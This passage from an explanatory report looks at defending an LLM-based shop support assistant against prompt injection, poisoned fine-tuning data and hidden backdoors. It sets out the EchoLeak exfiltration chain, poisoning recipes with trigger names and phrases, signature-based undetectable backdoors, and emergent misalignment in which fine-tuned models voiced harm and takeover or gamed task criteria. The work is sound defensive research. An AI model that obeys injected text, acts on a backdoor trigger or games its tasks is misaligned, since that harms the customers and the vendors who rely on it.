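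Newer models resist prompt injection much better, but stronger models are also stronger attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of an attacking model share notes while they searched for injections in 100 simulated scenarios. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within the full budget of 320. Weaker attacking models succeeded against it in fewer than 4% of scenarios within 150 attempts. At the full budget, the strongest attacker succeeded in 99% of scenarios against each of three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

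Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off the filters that Google normally runs around its Gemini models, so a deployed product might do better. They also chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, and a model that follows a harmless injected instruction might still refuse a damaging one. But the support assistant can't rely on such refusals, because a refund is an ordinary action and a request for one doesn't look dangerous.

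One kind of output check did work in another test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With a check in application code that examined each response before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is reliable when developers can specify exactly what the response must not contain, such as a particular password, but they have no comparable definition of a dishonest refund request.

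### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Web developers solved a problem that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, such as one for a surname, and a carelessly written program pastes them into its own database query. The solution is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the query's structure separately from the surname, so the database treats the surname as data whatever it contains.

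In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous. A database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Markers around the customer's email can make an injection less likely to work, but they can't rule it out. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully eliminated, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI has said much the same about prompt injection, and Anthropic has said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks isn't currently possible.

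David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", comparing it to a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the support assistant reading a customer's email should be able to do only what that customer could do on the shop's website. It could request a refund on the customer's own order, but it couldn't open another customer's order.

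Narisetty and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. After attempts to recognise malicious input failed, developers prevented SQL injection by fixing the structure of the query in advance. A vendor can build that kind of structure into the software around a language model, though not into the model itself.

### Designs that keep the email from choosing the action

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six defenses based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once a model has read it.

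The simplest is the action-selector pattern. The model reads the email and picks one item from a fixed list, such as "send the order status", "refund to the original card" or "pass to a person". The vendor's code carries out the choice and sends a prepared reply, and nothing from the tools goes back to the model. An injection can make the model pick the wrong item, but it can't add one to the list. But the shop loses freely written replies, which were probably a reason for using a language model, and any request the developers didn't foresee goes to a person.

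In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content. If a shop employee asks the assistant to email today's return figures to the manager, malicious instructions on a product page can't add a refund to the plan, although they could still corrupt what the email says. The pattern gives less protection when customers write to the assistant directly, because the model then makes its plan from the customer's email, so an attacker can influence the plan.

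The vendor can limit this influence with context minimisation, which removes text once the model no longer needs it. After the code approves a $34 refund, the model writes the reply from the order record and the decision, without seeing the email again, so the email can't make it promise a free kettle. But the reply also can't address anything else the customer mentioned, such as needing a replacement before Saturday.

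For large batches, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a map-reduce pattern. To count 400 emails by category, for example, a separate model call reads each email and returns only its category, and ordinary code counts the results. A hostile email can cause the model to return the wrong category for that email, but it can't affect how the system handles the other 399.

Two further patterns use separate models for planning and for reading. In the dual LLM pattern, a privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model handles the results through placeholders, much as a courier can deliver a sealed envelope without reading the letter. The code-then-execute pattern goes further by having the privileged model write a complete program. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published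 in 2025, combines this with checks on where each piece of data came from. On the support assistant it would work like this:

1. The vendor's software gives the privileged model a trusted request, such as "handle the damage claim in email 4512", and a list of tools. It leaves out the text of the email.
2. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the order number and whether the customer reports damage, looks up the order and refunds its price if there was damage.
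3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software on the vendor's server, runs the program. At the extraction step it sends the email to the quarantined model, which must return a number and a yes or no.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source. The order number came from the customer's email and the price from the shop's database.
5. Before it pays, the interpreter checks the call against rules that the vendor has written. The amount must come from the shop's database, the money must go to the card used for the order, and the order must belong to the customer who is writing. If a check fails, the program stops or asks a person.

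Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to refund every order in the shop to a stranger's account. The quarantined model may follow it but can return only a number and a yes or no, and the program has no step that refunds every order. The customer can still get $34 by lying about the kettle, but that is ordinary refund fraud, which would also work on a human clerk.

None of these designs requires access to the model's weights, because the vendor changes only the text it sends to the model and what its own code does with the output. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box. The limit on payments doesn't depend on assumptions about how the model behaves, so it still holds if the provider changes the model. These designs also help against backdoors. An odd phrase in a customer's email can't trigger a backdoor in the privileged model, because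 that model never receives the email. If the phrase triggers one in the quarantined model, the vendor's rules still limit the damage.

### What these designs cost

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no attack within its stated scope succeeded. It also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which the vendor pays for. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on other models and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models.

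Attacks get past guardrails mainly when a request leaves decisions to text that someone else wrote. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies the whole action, "pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and recipient to the file, and "do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves even the choice of action to the list. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded on 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the tasks that left the action open. On those open tasks, an attacker can phrase an injection as ordinary information, so a filter that looks for commands misses it.

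Several structural defences kept attack rates at or below 11% even on the open tasks, partly because they often allowed only tools that read data, which left the tasks undone. A support assistant with this restriction could not handle a request to "follow the steps in the attached letter from the courier". A shop can accept that, but a company selling a general-purpose assistant may be removing what its customers pay for.

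Writing the rules is also hard. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark, because CaMeL would have needed extensive rules for each setting and the benchmark's creators had reported that it completed no tasks. Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a set of permissions, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points on AgentDojo, but two models using it completed less than 7% of AgentDyn's tasks. ROPE, which blocks sensitive values that come from untrusted text, did better on both benchmarks, although some of the same researchers designed it. Rules for a narrow product are easier to write. The support assistant, for example, has two tools, and its vendor knows what a legitimate refund looks like.

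Some attacks still succeed against these systems, so their protection is weaker than the word "structural" suggests. Progent uses a language model to write its permissions, and a defence called DRIFT uses one to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT, to between 1.5% and 9.0% depending on the model. When a model writes or enforces a rule, the guarantee is only as good as that model's judgement. CaMeL's rules are fixed code, but the CaMeL paper shows that the system can still leak information indirectly, for example through whether a program takes a certain step.

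Researchers have also tested these defences less severely than filters. Narisetty and colleagues note that most of the published results come from fixed attacks, which had also made filters look strong. In their own small experiment, Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks on a weak open-weight model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, written with Progent in mind, did no better, at 2.6%, but they tried only one kind. For the support assistant, the strongest reason to trust a refund cap is that a programmer can read the few lines of code that enforce it.

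### EchoLeak

Fixed rules can fail too if they leave a gap. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could steal information by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack got past three safeguards.

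Microsoft had a classifier that looked for prompt injections, but the email read like an ordinary business request and the classifier passed it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's hidden instructions to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it didn't recognise one way of writing them. The attacker presented the address as an image, which the employee's program tried to load automatically. Another rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service fetched pages from anywhere, so it passed the request and the stolen details on to the attacker.

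Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. The case shows that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

The classifier was the only statistical guardrail. The link remover and the list of approved sites were fixed rules, and the attack succeeded because each rule covered fewer routes than its designers had assumed. Removing links in every format a programmer can think of is a weak rule, because one forgotten format defeats it. The support assistant's vendor could instead send replies as plain text and let only its own code add links, chosen from a short list. That rule is easier to check because it blocks everything it doesn't explicitly allow.

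Willison (2025) sees EchoLeak as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta", a system that combines private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The support assistant has all three, since it reads order records and strangers' emails and writes replies. The vendor can't do without the emails or the replies, but it can restrict the data. Its code can require the customer to log in, because attackers can forge an email's sender address, and then load only that customer's orders. Even a completely hijacked model would then have no other customer's records to leak.

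### What filters are still good for

Supporters of layered filters reply that imperfect defenses are still worth having, just as locks and spam filters make attacks harder even though determined attackers can get past them. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling detectors a useful but limited component that can block unsophisticated attacks.

In the competition, the benefit of adding a defence was uneven. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with the MELON defence, which raised the average from about nine attempts per success to about 250. With GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, MELON made no clear difference: the success rate was 1.9% without it and 2.4% with it. Once a participant had found a text that worked, the next attacker could start from it.

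Whether making an attack more expensive deters attackers depends on how much money they can make from it. Nobody would run many AI agents for hours to win one $34 refund. But if 5,000 shops use the same support assistant, a text that fools it at one shop will probably fool it at many. Attackers can also rent the closed model through the same API and practise on it without the vendor noticing, though they would have to guess the assistant's system prompt and filters. Structural limits make filters more useful by reducing what attackers can gain. If a successful attack can bring in at most $50, even a mediocre filter may make it unprofitable.

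The vendor can also limit the number of attempts. An attacker who gets five tries against a filter with a 1% miss rate has about a 5% chance of succeeding, instead of 95%. Blocking an account after several suspicious emails limits attempts only if new accounts are hard to open, which is a reason to accept refund requests only from customers with a past order.

For some harms, the vendor has only statistical guardrails, such as filters. If the assistant tells a customer that a faulty kettle is safe to use, the harm happens when the customer reads the reply, so a payment limit can't prevent it. The vendor can answer safety questions only with approved text, or let the model answer and accept some rate of error. A filter is also the only defence against bad text that the vendor can update within hours of a new attack, since the vendor has to wait for the provider to repair the model.

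### What the vendor can and cannot log

An attacker who needs many attempts leaves traces. David C advises recording the model's full inputs, outputs and tool use, and watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If two of the support assistant's refund requests are normally rejected each day for naming someone else's order, and 40 are rejected in an hour, somebody is probably testing the assistant. The vendor's code can then send all refund requests to a person for review until someone has investigated the failures.

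Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, describe what a vendor could record at each stage of a request. For retrieved documents, they suggest logging the source, ranking and hash of each passage, so that an investigator can see whether someone changed a document shortly before an incident. For tools, they would log every argument and flag unusual values. They would also record which actions went ahead without human approval and how soon staff reversed an action. A run of quick reversals suggests that the automation is going wrong, even if no filter has flagged a problem.

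Zhang and colleagues propose these measures in a position paper without testing them, and they acknowledge some drawbacks. A legitimate but complicated instruction can look just like an attack, so monitoring produces false alarms, as filtering does. Using a language model to inspect each message also slows the product down, so they suggest running quick fixed checks on everything and sending only doubtful cases to a model. Complete logs also collect customers' private messages in one place, which is a risk the vendor has to manage.

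With a closed model, a developer can log only what passes through the API. That excludes the model's activations, and the provider may also withhold the text in which the model reasons before it answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rigorous audit logging is infeasible with black-box access, because an investigator can't reliably tell whether an attacker's text or a flaw in the model caused a failure. They ask cloud providers to offer a standard interface that would reveal some of these signals without exposing the model.

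Their conclusion is too strong for questions about what the product did. The support assistant's logs can show that a certain email arrived at 10:02, that the model requested a $400 refund two seconds later and that the code blocked it. The vendor can also resend the same text to see how often the request recurs, if the provider still serves the same version of the model. If the request disappears when the vendor deletes one sentence from the email, that sentence probably contributed to it. But the vendor still can't tell whether the sentence was an ordinary prompt injection or triggered a backdoor.

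## What fine-tuning through a provider's interface changes

The guardrails described so far don't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning is the only way a vendor can have a closed model's weights changed for its own product, so vendors may see it as a way to harden the model.

### From uploaded examples to a model name

Suppose the support assistant's vendor wants to train a model on two thousand old support exchanges. It makes a file that pairs each customer message with the reply or tool call the model should produce. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, requires at least ten examples per job and suggests starting with 50 good ones. The vendor uploads the file, and the provider may screen it for forbidden content. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that OpenAI already did this.

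The vendor then chooses a base model and a training method. It can also set the number of epochs (passes through the file), how many examples go into each update, and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The provider's software runs the examples through the model and adjusts the weights to make the tokens of each example reply more probable. After minutes or hours, the service returns a name beginning with "ft:", which the vendor's code uses in its API calls instead of the base model's name. OpenAI also keeps copies of the model, called checkpoints, from the end of each of the last three epochs.

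Fine-tuning through a provider's interface may leave the model's original weights unchanged. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small correction to add to them. For example, a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can learn two narrow tables, one 4,096 by 32 and the other 32 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two tables hold about 262,000 numbers together. Google Cloud also describes a tuned model as the original combined with newly learned parameters. A correction of this size can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, as several of the experiments below show.

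The vendor gets some figures on how well the new model predicts replies like those in its training file. It can't see which weights changed, how the model's other behaviour changed, or how much of the provider's safety training survived. OpenAI checks some of this by testing each finished model in 13 categories of harmful output, such as hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. But none of the categories covers obeying an instruction hidden in an email or refunding someone else's order. OpenAI tells customers to run their own tests for such behaviour.

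### Whether fine-tuning hardens the model

The vendor could add to its file 300 emails that contain hidden instructions, each paired with a reply that ignores them. This would probably make the assistant better at resisting similar emails. OpenAI recommends fine-tuning for correcting failures to follow instructions.

Fine-tuning through a provider's interface makes some responses more probable, but it doesn't harden the model, because the same class of attack still works. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always succeeded, even against models that researchers with full access to the weights had trained to resist prompt injection. A vendor with 300 examples and no such access has little reason to expect better. The vendor also can't inspect what the fine-tuning changed, because the changes are in the weights.

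### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can also undo some of the provider's safety training. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They could train GPT-3.5 Turbo only through the API. Before and after one pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

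| Model and training data | Answers with the top harm score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse. Mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. Adding 500 of them to the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000, the rate was 22.1%, about four times what it was before fine-tuning.

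These models are now very old, and the numbers don't carry over to current ones. The vendor's two thousand exchanges are also narrower than Alpaca. Still, they are mostly examples of staff doing what customers asked, so training on them may have made the model more compliant in general. The vendor has to check this itself by sending the same hostile emails to the base model and the tuned one.

### Emergent misalignment

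In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes. The resulting model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements about harming people and taking over the world. They called this side effect emergent misalignment. A model trained on secure code did not show it.

The best-known figure from that work, a misalignment rate of about 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete. Given a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, one model ended the friendship when trained on secure code and described threatening the person with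 a gun when trained on insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally affected more (a correlation of 0.67), so the low count offers little reassurance to a vendor that uses a large closed model.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment with at least 90% of the task learned. They say closed services like OpenAI's don't provide the checkpoints this requires. According to its guide, OpenAI does provide checkpoints, but only from the end of each epoch. These experiments lasted one epoch, so such a checkpoint would have come too late. Since OpenAI lets a job start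 from an already tuned model, a vendor could instead split its examples over several small jobs and test the model after each one. With GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping works less well when the training examples are closer to the harm. All 12 models tested became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of task performance.

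*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains why the training data matters so much. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. After training, the prompts closer to that data tended to draw more harmful answers, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Training examples phrased as requests for code also produced about half as much misalignment as the same content phrased as requests for advice. Li and colleagues therefore reject the popular explanation that the model takes on an evil persona.

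If they are right, a vendor should look for damage first in messages like its training data, which for the support assistant is the customers' emails. The vendor can't measure the distances in advance, because that requires the closed model's activations.

Two other papers give reasons to distrust simple measurements of the effect, whether the results are good or bad. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that when a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, the result depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide large changes in particular behaviours, and that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. A pass in a provider's safety test can hide the same kinds of change and depends on the same choices.

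In an ordinary support archive, the closest equivalent to insecure code or reckless medical advice may be exchanges in which staff deflected customers with false statements about the returns policy. None of these experiments tested such data, so how much harm it would do is unknown, but the vendor would lose little by leaving it out.

### Training on customers' messages

A vendor might check its archive by splitting it into batches, training a trial model on each and keeping the batches that cause no problems. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can fail.

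In one study's main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 harmless lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the name became a backdoor trigger, and the trained copy answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the others.

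Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. In the 5,000 lists, the name and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German, and mostly credits the task. The added lists show that the task doesn't bring German by itself, which leaves the name. They express this as a formula for the share L of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

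L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively, through training. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. These are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the match doesn't confirm the idea because the constants were chosen to illustrate it.

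Besides hidden signals in numbers, the effect also appeared in models trained on old-fashioned bird names and in a small image classifier. In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a model gaming the criteria for its tasks under an instruction to do so. Trained on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction barely changed.

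More generally, screening training examples one by one can't catch every misuse of fine-tuning.

A support archive naturally has the structure that produced this effect, with many similar exchanges and some batches that share a name or phrase. Suppose the vendor pools exchanges from 50 shops, and the staff of one shop approved every refund without checking. That batch could teach the model to approve refunds whenever the shop's name appears. Clarke and colleagues didn't test a case like this, but the same logic applies. The vendor should therefore test the model trained on the whole archive, and send each test email both with and without the names and phrases that recur in the data.

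Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the replies in each exchange, which customers don't write. A hostile customer would therefore also have to get the shop to reply in the desired way, probably many times, since the effect needed hundreds of poisoned examples in most of these experiments. The risk is greater if the vendor trains on the assistant's own past replies, because a reply produced by a successful prompt injection would enter the training file as an example of a correct answer. The vendor should at least drop exchanges where staff later reversed a refund.

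Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that identify where examples came from. They haven't tested this as a defence, but when they removed the names from the number experiment, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings. The vendor can replace the names of customers and shops with placeholders, which also protects privacy, but it can't replace an odd phrase it hasn't noticed. The language experiments used only two small models and data made for the purpose, so nobody yet knows how strong the effect would be in a large closed model.

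### What OpenAI, Google and Amazon still offer

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to its *Deprecations* page, companies that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will last only as long as their base models. The guide lists three base models, all from the GPT-4.1 family of April 2025, and OpenAI scheduled the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, for shutdown in October 2026. OpenAI's evaluation platform is also scheduled to close on November 30, so customers will have to run OpenAI's recommended tests elsewhere.

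Google, by contrast, is still adding models that customers can fine-tune. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 20, 2026 list fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, with checkpoints, as generally available. That month's entries for the newer Gemini 4 models list many features but not fine-tuning. The delay between a model's release and its fine-tuning can leave customers without a replacement when an older model is shut down. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer described running a product on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down in June 2026. At the time, Google offered no Gemini 3 model that the customer could tune instead.

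Amazon sells fine-tuning through Bedrock, its service for running many companies' models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists four of Amazon's Nova language models, including Nova 2 Lite, and several of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. The only Anthropic model listed is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, so a vendor won't find a current Claude model to fine-tune there.

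### What the vendor loses and what it is spared

The vendor loses a way to make the model more reliable at narrow tasks. In a CaMeL-style design, it might have tuned the quarantined model to extract order numbers more accurately. It could also have trained a better filter on a year of attempted attacks. It can still do both with a small open-weight model, which may be enough for such tasks. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, for example, covers several versions of Google's Gemma 4.

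OpenAI's existing customers have a more urgent problem. A vendor that discovers in February 2027 that its training file contained poisoned exchanges won't be able to clean the file and retrain with OpenAI. It can only switch to an older tuned version, if it has one, or return to an untuned model. Keeping the tuned model also means staying on GPT-4.1, which is much less resistant to prompt injection than newer models. Any vendor that intends to keep a tuned model should test it thoroughly before January 6, while it can still train a replacement.

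A vendor that doesn't fine-tune avoids the side effects described above and keeps its customers' messages out of the weights. Someone else may also find a flaw in the base model first, because thousands of companies use it and researchers attack it in public. A vendor that does fine-tune is the only user of its variant, and nobody else is likely to test it beyond the provider's standard checks.

The vendor can get some of the benefit of fine-tuning by putting a few example exchanges in the system prompt. This uses more tokens per request and may work less well, but the vendor can read every example the model receives and quickly delete a bad one.

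## Why testing cannot rule out a hidden backdoor

Whether or not the vendor fine-tunes the model, it has to test the support assistant through the API before customers use it. If it sends 10,000 realistic customer emails and the assistant handles every one correctly, the vendor has strong evidence that ordinary mistakes are rare, but almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

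If the assistant fails on a share p of emails and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the vendor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At a million requests a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the vendor would need three million tests without a failure.

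The limit applies only to emails of the kind tested. If 50 of the 10,000 emails were in Portuguese, the vendor knows only that the failure rate on Portuguese emails is below about 6%. The limit also holds only if the vendor recognises every failure, since a wrong refund that looks right to the person grading the test counts as a success.

This reasoning fails for a backdoor because the attacker picks the input. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible sequences, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 300 million years. If ordinary customers never write the trigger, the failure rate on their emails can be zero. The 3/n limit is then correct for those emails, but the assistant will still fail every time for someone who knows the trigger.

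A malicious provider can build a trigger that no test through the API will find. Auditors may still find some backdoors, because attackers may choose triggers that are easy to guess, such as a company's name, and auditors have better methods than sending random text.

### A trigger that only its maker can produce

The proof comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company secretly wants to sell approvals to applicants. It uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The secret key produces a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company proceeds as follows:

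1. It trains an honest classifier and generates the two keys.
2. It adds a component containing the public key. This component treats part of each application as a message and some unimportant details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature.
3. When the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary application, the honest classifier's answer goes out unchanged.
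4. When the signature is valid, the added component replaces the answer with an approval.
5. To sell an approval, the company signs the applicant's details with the secret key and writes the signature into the unimportant digits.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a hidden backdoor can be added to a classifier produced by any training procedure. No efficient tester who can only send inputs and read outputs will find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time doesn't grow explosively with the length of the backdoor's cryptographic keys. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

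Catching a few triggered applications wouldn't help the bank much either. Each application needs its own signature, so the bank couldn't use the ones it had caught to make a new triggered application for testing the classifier.

A yes-or-no classifier is much simpler than a language model, but this matters little when the model is behind an API, because a dishonest provider could put the signature check in ordinary server code instead of in the weights. That code could check each email for a valid signature and, if it found one, replace the model's output with a refund request. The vendor would see a normal model in every test it ran. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, short enough to pass for the code at the end of a web link.

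### What someone with the weights could find

The signature construction isn't designed to hide the added component from people who can read the weights. They might notice it, though they still couldn't trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction that stays hidden from people who have both the weights and the training data, but they prove this only for simple networks with one hidden layer.

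In one such network, each unit i computes cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)), where x is the input, gᵢ is a list of random weights and bᵢ is a random offset. Training leaves these random numbers fixed and sets only how much each unit's output contributes to the final decision. A dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data but draws the weights gᵢ from a doctored source. They look random, but adding a secret vector to any input shifts every gᵢ·x by close to a whole number plus a half. A shift of a half turns a cosine into its negative, so every unit's output changes sign and the decision flips.

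An auditor could tell the doctored weights from honest ones only by solving problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. Newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of the same problems. This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees one input both before and after the change can get the secret vector by subtracting one from the other.

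Because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, checking the code and data would not expose the backdoor. An auditor who repeated the training, as Gensyn's OPEN-1B allows, would also have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the source of the random numbers.

Language models have many layers, and training normally changes all of them. Researchers have since extended the 2022 result in several directions, without reaching the models that providers sell:

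- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover networks with many layers. Even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell an altered network from an honest one. But the first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, and the other layers must meet a restriction on how much they stretch or shrink differences between inputs.
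- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, alter ordinary image classifiers that someone has already trained. Their triggers worked more than 93% of the time on a standard set of small photographs, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The proof compares the altered model with a copy of the original that has random noise in its weights, so it doesn't cover an auditor who has the original.
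- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) does treat language models. It relies on a way of scrambling programs so thoroughly that reading them reveals nothing useful. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions far from practical, and note that even the honest models would have to contain scrambled parts.

An auditor with the weights of a current language model may therefore have a chance of finding a backdoor, but the vendor has only the API, so the much broader black-box result applies.

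### When someone else poisoned the provider

An honest provider can also sell a model with a backdoor if an outsider has planted poisoned text where the provider collects training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. For example, poisoning 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would take about 155,000 documents of typical length.

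*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. The team, which included people from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise when trained on 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

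They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, behaved similarly. The Llama models mostly kept refusing when the trigger was similar but wrong, so a tester who comes close to the right phrase may get no sign that they are close.

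The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to the support assistant. Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is simpler than approving refunds for the right sender. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Still, the result removes the main reason to think that the size of a provider's training collection protects it.

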